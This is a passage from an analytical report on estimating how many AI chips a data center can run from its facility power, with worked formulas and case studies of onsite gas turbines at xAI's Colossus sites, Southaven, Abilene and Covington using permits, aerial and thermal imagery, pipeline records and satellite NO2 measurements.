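To estimate how many chips a site could run, an analyst divides its facility power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the servers, other IT equipment and cooling. The result depends heavily on which chip the owner installs. With the same power, a site using Nvidia's B200 can have about 1.7 times as much computing capacity as one using the older H100.

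### The formulas

Epoch AI uses these relationships for its data center database:

1. IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
2. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
3. Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip
4. H100-equivalents = performance ÷ operations per second of one H100

| Term | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | Facility power divided by IT power at peak | 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, 1.4 for others |
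| Chip power | Maximum rated power of one chip alone | 0.7 kW for an H100, 1.2 kW for a B200 |
| Server overhead | Power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips | 1.82 for H100 servers, 1.53 for B200 servers |
| IT overhead | Power of all IT equipment divided by the power of the AI servers | 1.14 |
| Operations per second | Peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic | 1.979 quadrillion for an H100, 5 quadrillion for a B200 |

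The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server. For the B200, it comes from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of the chips. Supermicro's *AI SuperCluster NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a sales brochure, gives the rack's total power as 132 kW, or 1.83 kW per chip. The brochure also lists eight 33 kW power shelves, which total 264 kW, so half are evidently spares. Using the shelves' combined rating would halve the estimated number of chips.

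The IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and management computers. Epoch AI took its figure of 1.14 from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 cluster. Multiplying the two overheads gives 1.74, so each B200 needs about 2.09 kW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it needs about 2.9 kW of facility power.

The factor of 1.74 is too low for H100s, whose servers use more power relative to their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100's share of IT power at 1.45 kW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) matches 100,000 H100s with 139 MW, which implies 1.39 kW each. Multiplying the H100's 0.7 kW by 1.74 would give 1.22 kW and overstate the number of chips by 14% to 19%.

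These figures are for peak power. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 400 MW of facility power would therefore average 240 to 320 MW. An analyst who put that average into the first formula would undercount the chips by 20% to 40%.

### A worked example: 400 MW

Take a site with 400 MW of facility power and B200 chips.

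- **IT power.** At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site has 286 MW for IT equipment. At 1.2, it has 333 MW.
- **Chips.** At 2.09 kW each, that is enough for about 137,000 to 160,000 B200s.
- **H100-equivalents.** Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so the site has the computing capacity of about 346,000 to 403,000 H100s.

If the site used H100s at 1.39 kW each, it could run more chips, about 206,000 to 240,000, but would have only about 60% of the computing capacity. A chip count can therefore be misleading without the chip model.

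The next table repeats the calculation for two more chips, Nvidia's B300 (the successor to the B200) and Amazon's Trainium2. It uses the power and performance figures in Epoch AI's documentation.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.39 kW | 206,000–240,000 | 206,000–240,000 |
| B200 | 2.09 kW | 137,000–160,000 | 346,000–403,000 |
| B300 | 2.22 kW | 129,000–150,000 | 326,000–380,000 |
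| Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 328,000–383,000 | 215,000–251,000 |

The B300 provides slightly fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than the B200 because it uses more power and has the same 8-bit rating. Its larger memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic help it answer users' questions, but these advantages aren't included in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses 8-bit performance because it believes most of the largest training runs use that format.

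The Trainium2 row is less certain than the others. Amazon has not published power specifications for the chip, so Epoch AI estimated the 0.87 kW figure from its own analysis of data centers. Using that figure to check the power of an Amazon site would be partly circular.

### Two ways to double the result by mistake

Nvidia often gives two performance figures for the same chip. The higher one assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the calculations when enough of the model's values are zero. This shortcut rarely applies in practice. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a rack with sparsity and 360 quadrillion without. Dividing the second figure by the rack's 72 chips gives the 5 quadrillion per chip used above. Comparing the B200's figure with sparsity to the H100's figure without it would make each B200 seem worth about five H100s.

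The name "GB200" causes a similar problem. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two B200 chips and one ordinary processor, so a 72-chip rack has 36 GB200s. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources give a number of "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean individual B200s. An analyst who took the number to mean modules would count twice as many chips as there are. If the source also gives the power, dividing it by the stated number normally shows which meaning is right.

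### Guessing the chip

Epoch AI infers which chips a data center uses from its owner and the date. It estimates which chips each company owns over time and assumes they start running about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center operational by the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s, and that a Google site operational in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of Google's own chips.

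The likely chip model depends on when the servers start running, which can be a year or more after the owner applies for the permit. If construction is delayed, the owner may install a newer chip than the one on sale at the time of the application. The site could then have much more computing capacity with the same power supply. An estimate for a planned site is therefore safer if it gives megawatts first and then the number of chips for each likely model.

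### Checking the formulas against SpaceX's prospectus

Few owners publish both the number of chips in a cluster and its power. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives both for three clusters at the Colossus sites: about 130 MW of "compute power" for 100,000 H100s, 210 MW for 110,000 GB200s and 220 MW for 110,000 GB300s.

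The next table compares SpaceX's figures with the power these chips should need according to their specifications. It uses Epoch AI's figure of 1.45 kW of IT power per H100.

| Cluster | SpaceX's figure | Servers alone | All IT equipment | Whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 128 MW | 145 MW | 174–203 MW |
| 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 202 MW | 230 MW | 276–322 MW |
| 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 214 MW | 244 MW | 293–341 MW |

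SpaceX's power figures are 2% to 4% above the estimates for servers alone and 9% to 11% below those for all IT equipment. They also show that SpaceX counts individual chips. If its 110,000 GB200s were two-chip modules, their servers alone would need about 403 MW.

The prospectus defines PUE in its glossary but doesn't define "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes it to mean the power of the AI servers and multiplies it by an IT overhead of 1.14 to get IT power, which turns 210 MW into 239 MW. This reading is the most likely because it fits all three clusters. But SpaceX could mean IT power if its other IT equipment uses unusually little electricity. An IT overhead of 1.02 to 1.04 would explain the figures, and it falls within Epoch AI's range of 1.00 to 1.35.

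"Compute power" is much less likely to mean facility power, because cooling, networking and electrical losses together would then have to add no more than about 4% to the power of the servers. SpaceX also describes the Colossus sites as having about 1 GW of compute power "with additional power capacity available for data center operations", which suggests that it counts cooling separately.

The cooling equipment at Colossus 2 supports the number of chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counted 119 chillers there in August 2025, or about 200 MW of cooling, and judged that enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. However, Epoch AI's cooling estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of the figures it checked them against, so this method is too imprecise to distinguish server power from IT power.

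The choice of reading has a large effect on the estimated number of chips. For the GB200 cluster, 210 MW gives these results:

| Reading of "compute power" | Estimated chips | Error against 110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 115,000 | 4% too high |
| IT power | 101,000 | 9% too low |
| Facility power | 72,000–84,000 | 24% to 35% too low |

The same mistake can make a power plant look too big for its data center. If the servers alone need 210 MW, the whole facility needs about 287 to 335 MW. Someone who took 210 MW as the whole load might conclude that a 300 MW plant had 90 MW to spare, when it might not carry the full load on its own.

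### Other undefined megawatts

SpaceX still gives power figures without defining them. Bavto (2026), writing for the data vendor Baxtel, reports that the company announced 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute" for the second quarter of 2026 but did not explain how that relates to IT power. If the figure means server power, IT power is about 200 MW higher, a difference large enough for more than 90,000 B200s.

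OpenAI disclosed that it was using an estimated 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which could likewise mean either IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it means IT power, partly because 1.9 GW of facility power would imply surprisingly few chips. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, compared with just over 1 million if the figure is facility power.

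When a figure is undefined, an analyst can calculate the result for each possible meaning, then look for a chip count or an equipment list that rules out some of those meanings.

### Combining the errors

An estimate based on a permit also has to allow for spare machines. In most backup arrangements, between 75% and 98% of the generators' nameplate capacity is usable. If a site has 465 MW of backup generators that cover its whole load, facility power is therefore between 349 and 456 MW. The table shows how much each uncertainty changes the estimate of computing capacity when the others stay fixed.

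| Uncertainty | Range | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Usable power | 75% to 98% of nameplate | 1.31 |
| Peak PUE | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.17 |
| Chip type | H100 or B200 | 1.68 |
| All three together | | 2.56 |

The lowest combination gives about 179,000 H100-equivalents and the highest about 460,000. Chip type affects the estimate most, and it is often the easiest of the three to narrow down. If the site is known to use B200s, the range shrinks to about 301,000 to 460,000, and the number of spare generators becomes the main uncertainty.

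That ranking depends on how much is known about the site. In its documentation, Epoch AI allows for a PUE from 1.1 to 1.7 when converting a company's total power. Across that range, the result varies by a factor of 1.55, almost as much as it does with chip type. The IT overhead, which the table holds at 1.14, could also change the result by a factor of 1.35.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a wider range than usable power and peak PUE alone would give. A 400 MW site with a peak PUE of 1.3 has an estimated 308 MW of IT power, so the range is about 220 to 430 MW. With B200s, the site would have between about 266,000 and 521,000 H100-equivalents.

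An estimate from a permit alone should probably have a wider range, because Epoch AI often has other evidence. The range also assumes that the permit covers the load being estimated. At Stargate Abilene, using the 360 MW onsite plant to estimate the whole campus's power would give a figure too low by more than a factor of three, a larger error than the table's three uncertainties combined.

The opposite error occurs when owners build the power supply before they have the chips. Bavto reports that Elon Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX's goal was to have "far more power cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs", because the chips cost so much more. At such a site, the formulas can correctly estimate how many chips the power supply could run even though many of them have yet to arrive.

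## Checking whether permitted machines are installed and running

Owners may never install machines they have permits for, and some install machines before they have a permit. To find out what a data center can run today, an analyst has to look at the site, and then at fuel and operating records, because an installed machine may be idle.

### How much of the planned capacity exists

In his mid-2026 survey of onsite power, Thomas used permits, company filings and satellite images to sort the 59 projects by status. The last column shows the average capacity per project in each group.

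| Status | Projects | Capacity | Share of capacity | Average project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced only | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60% | 1,615 MW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 36% | 2,030 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% | 182 MW |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% | 498 MW |

Ten of the 59 projects had at least started building their power plants, but those ten account for only 3.5% of the total capacity. The average permitted project is about eleven times as large as the average one under construction. So far, a permit for several gigawatts has been weaker evidence of a real power plant than a permit for 100 or 200 MW.

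About three quarters of the operating capacity is at the two Colossus sites, where xAI ran many turbines without a permit, so not all of the operating capacity passed through the earlier stages.

Status labels also don't always show whether generating equipment is installed or in regular use. Thomas's forecast for 2027 includes about 7.8 GW at projects "under construction", seven times the figure in the table, because it counts any site where the data center is being built. At Stargate Frontier, for example, five buildings were going up, but satellite images showed no generating equipment yet. "Operating" capacity includes all 360 MW at Stargate Abilene, though Crusoe says those turbines are only for backup.

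The date of an application can also be misleading. In April 2026, Virginia passed a law that set stricter emission standards for data centers' diesel generators starting July 1. Developers filed 19 applications, totaling 2.8 GW, in time to use the old standards, according to public records obtained by Oil & Gas Watch. Nearly two thirds of the applications arrived in the last two weeks of June. The application for the largest new campus, AVAIO Digital's Project Hercules in Appomattox County, covered 280 generators with a capacity of 840 MW and was filed on April 9, the day after the governor signed the law.

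These applications peaked in June 2026 because of the deadline, so the peak is weak evidence of when the generators will arrive, or whether they will. Developers rushing to meet the deadline also had a reason to request every generator they might eventually want.

The deadline could also make a project look smaller than it is. On June 30 Google applied for 21 generators at Project Skye in Chesterfield County, enough for one building on a campus that could have four. Generators for the other three buildings will have to meet the new standards. Someone who took the June application as the whole project would count only about a quarter of it.

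### Counting machines from above

Satellite photographs are the most common way to check a permit's equipment list. At a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, they are sharp enough to identify most outdoor power equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks and square air filters, and usually stand in rows facing the same way. Backup generators look like long, pale containers lined up beside the main building and, unlike chillers, have no visible fans.

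Counting the machines on site can show how far along a project is. In May 2026, Thomas could see 18 of the 32 engines planned for the first phase of EdgeConneX's campus in New Albany, Ohio. That phase has a capacity of 126 MW, so about 71 MW was in place.

Photographs are also useful for checking company announcements. In April 2025 the developer Khazna said the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but an analyst who relied on the announcement would have overestimated the project's progress by about four months.

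The main practical limits are cost and timing. A recent high-resolution image can cost a few hundred to several thousand dollars. Free images are often older, and the user can't choose the date. Clouds can hide a site for weeks in rainy regions. Even a clear image can't show whether a generator has fuel, a working connection or a load to supply.

Airplanes and drones can photograph the machines at closer range, from the side, and on a chosen day. For example, images from flights over Memphis in April 2025 showed more turbines at Colossus 1 than xAI had requested permits for.

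### Covington: installed before the permit

A few photographs can add a lot to the information in a permit file, as they did for the Serverfarm data center in Covington, Georgia. The power company VoltaGrid planned to run its 33 gas generators as a 90 MW plant until the site's grid connection was ready. Inside Climate News' *Georgia’s First ‘Pop-Up’ Power Plant for Data Centers Faces Scrutiny* reports that this is the first known attempt in Georgia to power a data center this way. In mid-June 2026 neither company had a final permit, so the state's files described two proposals, one for these generators and one for the data center's diesel backup.

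A state notice about the project in November 2025 prompted a local nonprofit, Sustainable Newton, to look into it. The group's president, Maurice Carter, told Rives that he heard someone had seen construction, so he drove to the site in mid-June and took pictures. A drone flight followed. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *VoltaGrid and Serverfarm Enforcement Request* (2026) used aerial images to show that VoltaGrid had built at least eight of the gas engines and was working on all 33, and that Serverfarm had installed at least 36 of the 37 diesel generators.

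A newspaper photographer independently recorded the work on June 25, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia agency orders data center's pop-up power plant to halt construction* (2026). State officials inspected the site and then issued notices of violation, the law center said in WABE's *Atlanta area data center, power plant accused of building generators without permit*. The officials also ordered VoltaGrid to stop building, and at the end of August the company was still waiting for its permit.

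The photographs indicate a capacity between the zero in the permit record and the 90 MW in the application. Each gas engine has a capacity of 3.3 MW, according to the law center's letter, so the eight finished ones had about 26 MW and all 33 would have 109 MW. Five spare engines could explain why the application gives only 90 MW, since the other 28 could deliver about 92 MW, but none of the published accounts mentions spares.

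The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's first data center pop-up power plant is breaking rules, groups say* (2026) reports that the diesel generators got their final permit only around the end of June, when nearly all of them were already on the site. An analyst who assumed that installation follows the permit would have dated their installation too late.

### Seeing which machines are hot

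A thermal camera detects infrared radiation, so it can show which turbines are running. Exhaust leaves the stack of a trailer-mounted gas turbine at roughly 450 to 530°C, according to figures compiled in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the turbines in Southaven. A running machine is therefore easy to pick out against a background at air temperature.

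The image doesn't show how much power the machine is making. A turbine at half load still has very hot exhaust, and one that has just shut down can stay warm for a while. The image also covers only one moment.

A single thermal image may not show whether turbines run regularly or only for backup. In late March 2026, Floodlight filmed Stargate Abilene with a thermal camera and found one of its 10 gas turbines running. That turbine could have been running for a test, which would fit Crusoe's statement that the turbines are only for backup. But the plant could also run regularly and have been lightly used that day.

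Other records show that the plant had more than one working turbine. Qiang and colleagues cite 2026 exhaust test reports, on file with the Texas regulator, for seven of the 10 Abilene turbines. A turbine has to run during such a test, so at least those seven worked. The thermal image gives a lower limit on the number of working turbines, and test reports can raise it.

The same problem arose in Southaven, where Floodlight's thermal images showed 15 of 27 turbines running while public records showed that 18 had run since November, according to ABC 17 News. Several flights at different times of day would narrow the gap, but flights are expensive. Floodlight says in *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* that until recently it rented a camera for each flight.

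Satellites may make repeated checks easier. In March 2026, SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That should be enough to show whether a row of turbines is hot, though neighboring stacks may blur together.

### Gas deliveries, noise and official records

A gas plant can't run without fuel, so pipeline records can show roughly how much electricity it makes. Operators of interstate pipelines in the United States post daily how much gas is scheduled for each delivery point. Every quarter, they also file with federal regulators a list of customers and the pipeline capacity each has reserved. Operators of pipelines that stay within one state publish less, which limits this check in Texas.

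Pipelines usually post scheduled gas volumes in dekatherms, each equal to 1 MMBtu. Suppose a pipeline schedules 100,000 dekatherms a day for a data center's power plant. At a heat rate of 9 MMBtu per MWh, the plant could generate about 11,100 MWh a day, an average of 463 MW. At a heat rate of 13, the average would be 321 MW. The turbine models listed in the permit file help narrow this range.

Reserved capacity shows how much gas the owner expects to need on a busy day, and a sudden increase can show when the site expanded. For example, the reserved capacity at the Southaven site rose on May 7, 2026, the same month the turbine fleet reached 1.5 GW. Scheduled deliveries are closer to actual use, although the plant may burn a little more or less than scheduled, and a delivery point may serve more than one customer.

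Noise complaints are less precise, but a log of them can show roughly when a plant first ran and whether it runs at night. Residents near Vantage's VA2 in Virginia, for example, have complained about its gas turbines, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Complaints can't show how many turbines are running, and neighbors may be hearing chillers or construction work.

Local building departments can also supply dates. In 2026, the city of Vineland, New Jersey, issued stop-work orders at a data center, including one for moving fuel cells onto the site without permission. That order shows that the fuel cells were there by the date it was issued, before anyone was allowed to install them, but it doesn't give a complete inventory. The developer, DataOne, said the orders covered only "equipment placement work", and WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reports that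 it was still unclear exactly what was on the site.

Regulators often have the most useful operating records but haven't published them. In July 2026, a consultant for the operator of the Southaven turbines gave Mississippi's environmental department a table of the hours each turbine ran in June. A public records request for such a table can replace many thermal imaging flights.

### Measuring exhaust from space

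Satellites can measure nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), one of the nitrogen oxides in turbine exhaust, from the sunlight it absorbs. Qiang and colleagues used two satellite instruments, TEMPO and TROPOMI, to look for NO₂ from the Southaven turbines, which power Colossus 2. TEMPO stays above North America and scans it every daylight hour, while TROPOMI passes over once a day.

The researchers measured how much more NO₂ there was within 5 km of the turbines than in comparable areas 10 to 20 km away. They then compared that difference with the difference during the same period in 2024 and 2025, matching each TEMPO scan by day and hour. This removes most of the effect of the seasons and of the area's existing traffic and industry.

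The results are in quadrillions of NO₂ molecules above each square centimeter of ground:

| Instrument and period | Increase in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO, April–July | 1.10 | 0.58 to 1.66 |
| TEMPO, August–September | 2.69 | 2.20 to 3.22 |
| TROPOMI, April–July | 0.79 | 0.54 to 1.05 |
| TROPOMI, August–September | 2.17 | 1.22 to 3.21 |

The April–July increase in the TEMPO data is equal to about 49% of the average NO₂ over the area in the previous two years.

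To see how unusual this was, the researchers compared Southaven with 655 other urban locations in the United States. They scored each location's change from April to July against its normal year-to-year variation. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score anywhere from 2020 to 2025 was 2.68. The median change at the other locations was close to zero, so neither nationwide weather nor a change in satellite data processing can explain the increase.

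Several other results suggest that the turbines were the source. The extra NO₂ extended downwind from the site and fell by half within about 4 km. Two existing power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times what they reported to produce the same increase. Construction is also an unlikely cause, because the change was −0.14 (interval −0.33 to 0.13) in mid-2025, when crews were working at the site but the first turbines had not yet arrived.

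About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase in NO₂, and the researchers estimate that the turbines' emissions cause about four premature deaths a year. The nearest official NO₂ monitors with recent data are 25 km or more away, so ground measurements could not have shown the increase.

### What the satellites can say about capacity

Over 14 months, each additional 100 MW of turbines without SCR was associated with a rise of 0.16 in NO₂ (interval 0.05 to 0.26). The researchers left out turbines with SCR because those emit about a tenth as much per megawatt-hour.

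This is good evidence that the turbines were running, but it is too imprecise to measure how many there were. Dividing the April–July increase of 1.10 by 0.16 gives an estimate of about 690 MW without SCR, but the site averaged about 1,250 MW. Using the two ends of the interval gives about 420 MW and 2,200 MW. This division ignores the seasonal adjustment in the researchers' model, but the model's slope is also unstable, falling by half, to 0.08, when August and September 2026 are left out.

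The method can also miss large power plants. In the conditions around Southaven, the researchers could detect emissions down to about 100 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Turbines without SCR would reach that level at an output of about 220 MW, and turbines with SCR at about 2.5 GW.

The turbines at Abilene have SCR. The estimated NO₂ change there was 0.19, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.51, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Exhaust tests put the turbines' emissions at about 0.02 kg per megawatt-hour, which means the plant would emit only about 7 kg an hour even at its full 360 MW. A missing NO₂ signal is therefore almost no evidence that a plant with SCR is idle.

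Detection can also be slow. The first turbines arrived in Southaven in August 2025, but the increase became statistically clear only when the researchers included data from May 2026. By then, a photograph would have shown dozens of machines.

### How much power the Southaven turbines produced

Qiang and colleagues calculated the turbines' total emissions from an inventory they built, not from the satellite data. The inventory multiplies each unit's capacity by its running hours, fuel use and emission rate. It gives an average of 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour from April to July 2026. The units without SCR generated 78% of the electricity and produced 98% of these emissions, at a rate of 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour.

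These figures are enough to work out the fleet's average output:

1. The units without SCR emitted 98% of 216 kg, or about 212 kg an hour.
2. At 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour, that corresponds to about 460 MW.
3. If 460 MW was 78% of the total, the whole fleet averaged about 590 MW.

The study's supplement gives total generation of 1,726 gigawatt-hours for the same four months, which also works out to an average of 590 MW. Both figures come from the same inventory, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence for the estimate.

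Installed capacity grew from 1.0 GW in April to about 1.8 GW by July and averaged about 1.5 GW. The fleet's average output was roughly 40% of that average capacity, or about 0.6 GW, so using the final 1.8 GW as an estimate of average output would have been three times too high. Some units were probably spares, and others had only just arrived. Average output also understates the plant's peak load.

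The weakest part of the inventory is its estimate of the turbines' output. The researchers had running hours but no measurements of each unit's output, so they assumed that a running turbine produced 80% of its rated power. Average output would have been about 440 MW if the true figure was 60%, and about 740 MW if it was 100%. They also had running hours only for June and assumed that each model ran for the same share of the time in the other three months.

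The June records are still the best direct evidence of what ran. The averages in this table are the month's totals divided by 720 hours. The megawatt figures are based on the 80% assumption, minus 3% for losses.

| Units | Listed | Ran in June | Total running hours | Average number running | Average power delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With SCR | 14 | 14 | 7,139 | 10 | 123 MW |
| Without SCR | 45 | 38 | 14,300 | 20 | 494 MW |
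| All | 59 | 52 | 21,439 | 30 | 617 MW |

The table also shows that a thermal camera would have found only about 30 hot exhausts at a typical moment in June, or about half the units on the list. Over the whole month, 52 of the listed units ran at some point.

Gas deliveries provide a more independent test. The researchers took the gas scheduled for the site from July 13 to September 30 and calculated that burning it would emit between 181 and 309 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. The range is wide mainly because they didn't know the exact heat rate of the units without SCR and tried values from 9 to 13 MMBtu per MWh. Based on the emission rates they used, the gas was enough for those units to generate roughly 500 to 800 MW.

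The inventory's figure for the same units was 460 MW from April to July. Their installed capacity was about 20% higher in August and September, so the same pattern of use would have produced about 550 MW, which is within the range from the gas records but near the bottom. If the turbines had run at only 60% of their rated power, the figure would have been about 415 MW, below the range. The gas records therefore support an average of 590 MW for April to July and suggest that 440 MW is too low.

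The turbines may also have run harder later in the summer. After adjusting for weaker winds, the study still found that the increase in NO₂ was almost twice as large in August and September as from April to July, while capacity without SCR grew by only 20%. Some of the difference could come from changes in how long NO₂ lasts in the air, which the wind adjustment doesn't cover. Hourly output for each turbine would show whether they ran harder, but the fleet's hourly emissions aren't publicly reported. The next best evidence would be each turbine's running hours for August and September.

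## Colossus 1 in Memphis: 15 turbines in the application, 35 on the ground

xAI turned a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis into the Colossus 1 data center in 2024. The site is a good test case because a permit application, photographs, utility statements and a chip count exist for roughly the same months. In early 2025, an estimate based only on the turbines in the application would have been more than a third too low. An estimate that counted every hot turbine at its full rating and added the grid supply could have been about 40% too high.

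### June to August 2024: turbines with no permit file

On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city, but said little about how the site would get its power. Residents were the first to notice rows of gas turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

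On July 19 the law center requested the county's records for the address. A county attorney replied on August 1 that there were no applications to build or operate anything there, and no notes of meetings about the project. The health department also confirmed that the turbines had no air permit, The Daily Memphian reported that month in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*.

The law center had no equipment table, so it counted the turbines from outside the site. Its letter to the health department, *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024), reported at least 18 turbines in satellite images. Four were 16 MW SMT-130s, identifiable from the property line. The other 14 were smaller, reportedly 2.5 MW each, for a total of about 100 MW. Three more turbines were on the site but did not seem to be running yet.

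The estimate's main weakness was the rating of the smaller turbines, which came from an X user with no connection to xAI who had looked at satellite images. According to the letter, nobody had publicly verified the make or model. If the smaller turbines were rated at 5 MW each, the total would have been 134 MW.

The grid supply was easier to establish. The site originally had access to only 8 MW, and the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas & Water (MLGW), raised this to 50 MW over the summer, according to Industrial News' *TVA approves Elon Musk’s controversial data centre plan for more power*. The utility's chief executive told the city council that xAI could use up to 150 MW at peak times, WREG reported. In late August, an observer could count about 150 MW of supply, with 50 MW from the grid and about 100 MW from turbines that had no permit file.

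### January 2025: an application for 15

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock. Its plan to keep using turbines became public when The Daily Memphian obtained the application, according to Hardiman's *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution*. The 15 turbines were SMT-130s, which Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* rates at about 16.5 MW each, or about 247 MW in total.

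The application covered only the permanent plant that xAI wanted, and xAI maintained that the temporary turbines needed no permit. The application could therefore describe the permanent plant accurately and still omit most of the turbines on the site.

Exhaust treatment is a better clue than turbine model to which machines were permanent. The temporary turbines had no selective catalytic reduction (SCR), and xAI planned to start using it only after the permit was approved, according to the software developer Willison. The model doesn't separate the two groups because the permanent plant has SMT-130s, the portable version of the Titan 130, and xAI was already using four of these without a permit in August 2024.

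### April 2025: photographs and thermal images

In the spring of 2025, the law center and the flying organization SouthWings photographed 35 turbines at the site. The law center dates the photographs to April 9, but its client, the civil rights organization NAACP, later said they showed the site in March. April 9 may be the date the law center released them. The date matters for the comparison with grid power, which was changing that spring.

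In a letter to the health department quoted by Oil & Gas Watch, the law center calculated that the 35 turbines had a combined capacity of 421 MW. That is only 70% more than the 247 MW in the application, although there were more than twice as many turbines. The turbines averaged 12 MW, so many of them must have been smaller than the SMT-130. If 15 were SMT-130s, the other 20 averaged about 8.7 MW. Assuming all 35 were SMT-130s would have given an estimate of 578 MW.

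In April, xAI had applied for a permit for 15 turbines but had no permit for any. Data Center Dynamics mistakenly described those 15 as permitted when it reported that xAI had more than double that number.

In August 2024, the law center estimated that 18 turbines could emit about 130 tons of NOx a year. In 2025, it estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year for 35 turbines. Estimated emissions grew at least ninefold while capacity grew about fourfold. They grew faster than capacity mainly because the earlier estimate used a much lower emission rate for the small turbines.

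Days after the law center released the photographs, Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. On April 24 the law center arranged another flight, this time with a thermal camera, and found that at least 33 of the turbines were hot.

The power figures alone could not have disproved the mayor's statement, because 15 large turbines could have been enough to run the site. Fifteen SMT-130s at full output could supply 247 MW, and 150 MW from the grid would have brought the total to 397 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 278 MW of IT power from February 2025, or about 389 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. It took the thermal images to show that many more than 15 turbines were running.

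### How much power came from the grid

The grid supply in April is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Data Center Dynamics reports that it rose to 150 MW in November 2024, but the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, probably only approved the increase then. In January 2025 the utility was still working to meet xAI's first request (Mathews, 2025, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*).

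By May 5 the full 150 MW was available. MLGW (2025) said that 142 MW came through a new substation and 8 MW through an older one nearby. It expected to supply another 150 MW by December, if TVA approved.

Hardiman (2026) reports in *From partial records to massive bills* that xAI's electricity bills show usage rising in April, when the site appeared to connect fully to the new substation for the first time. The grid could therefore have been supplying between about 50 and 150 MW on the day of the thermal flight. Daily meter readings for April would show how much it supplied that day.

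The bills averaged $4.5 million a month in 2025. If xAI paid 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it drew an average of roughly 90 to 125 MW from the grid over the year. This is consistent with a small supply until April and a much larger one afterwards.

### The estimate at each stage

The table takes the power supply an observer could have counted and divides it by a peak PUE of 1.4. It counts each of the 33 hot turbines at the average of 12 MW, which gives 397 MW.

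| Date | Supply counted | Total | Estimated IT power | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 turbines and 50 MW from the grid | 149 MW | 106 MW | 35 MW on August 11, 139 MW on September 2 |
| January 2025 | 15 turbines in the application | 247 MW | 176 MW | 278 MW in February |
| April 2025, low grid supply | 33 hot turbines and 50 MW from the grid | 447 MW | 319 MW | 278 MW |
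| April 2025, high grid supply | 33 hot turbines and 150 MW from the grid | 547 MW | 391 MW | 278 MW |

The August estimate falls between Epoch AI's two figures because xAI was installing chips so quickly. At 1.39 kW of IT power per H100, 106 MW is enough for about 76,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site went from 25,000 to 100,000 chips in three weeks, so an estimate could be out of date before it was published.

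The January estimate is 37% below Epoch AI's February figure. Adding the 150 MW of grid power that xAI had requested would have raised the estimate to 284 MW, within about 2% of Epoch's. That match would have been misleading, because the full grid supply had not arrived and the site was relying on turbines that were not in the application.

The high April estimate is 41% above Epoch AI's figure. It implies about 281,000 H100s, but the site had about 200,000 chips (150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version with more memory). Even if the grid supplied only 50 MW, the estimate would be 15% too high.

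Epoch AI's figure is also somewhat uncertain because it describes what the installed chips could draw at peak, and on the February date xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips, not 200,000. If only 150,000 were working, the site would have needed about 292 MW of facility power, and the April estimates would overstate the actual load by even more.

### Why counting every hot turbine gives too much

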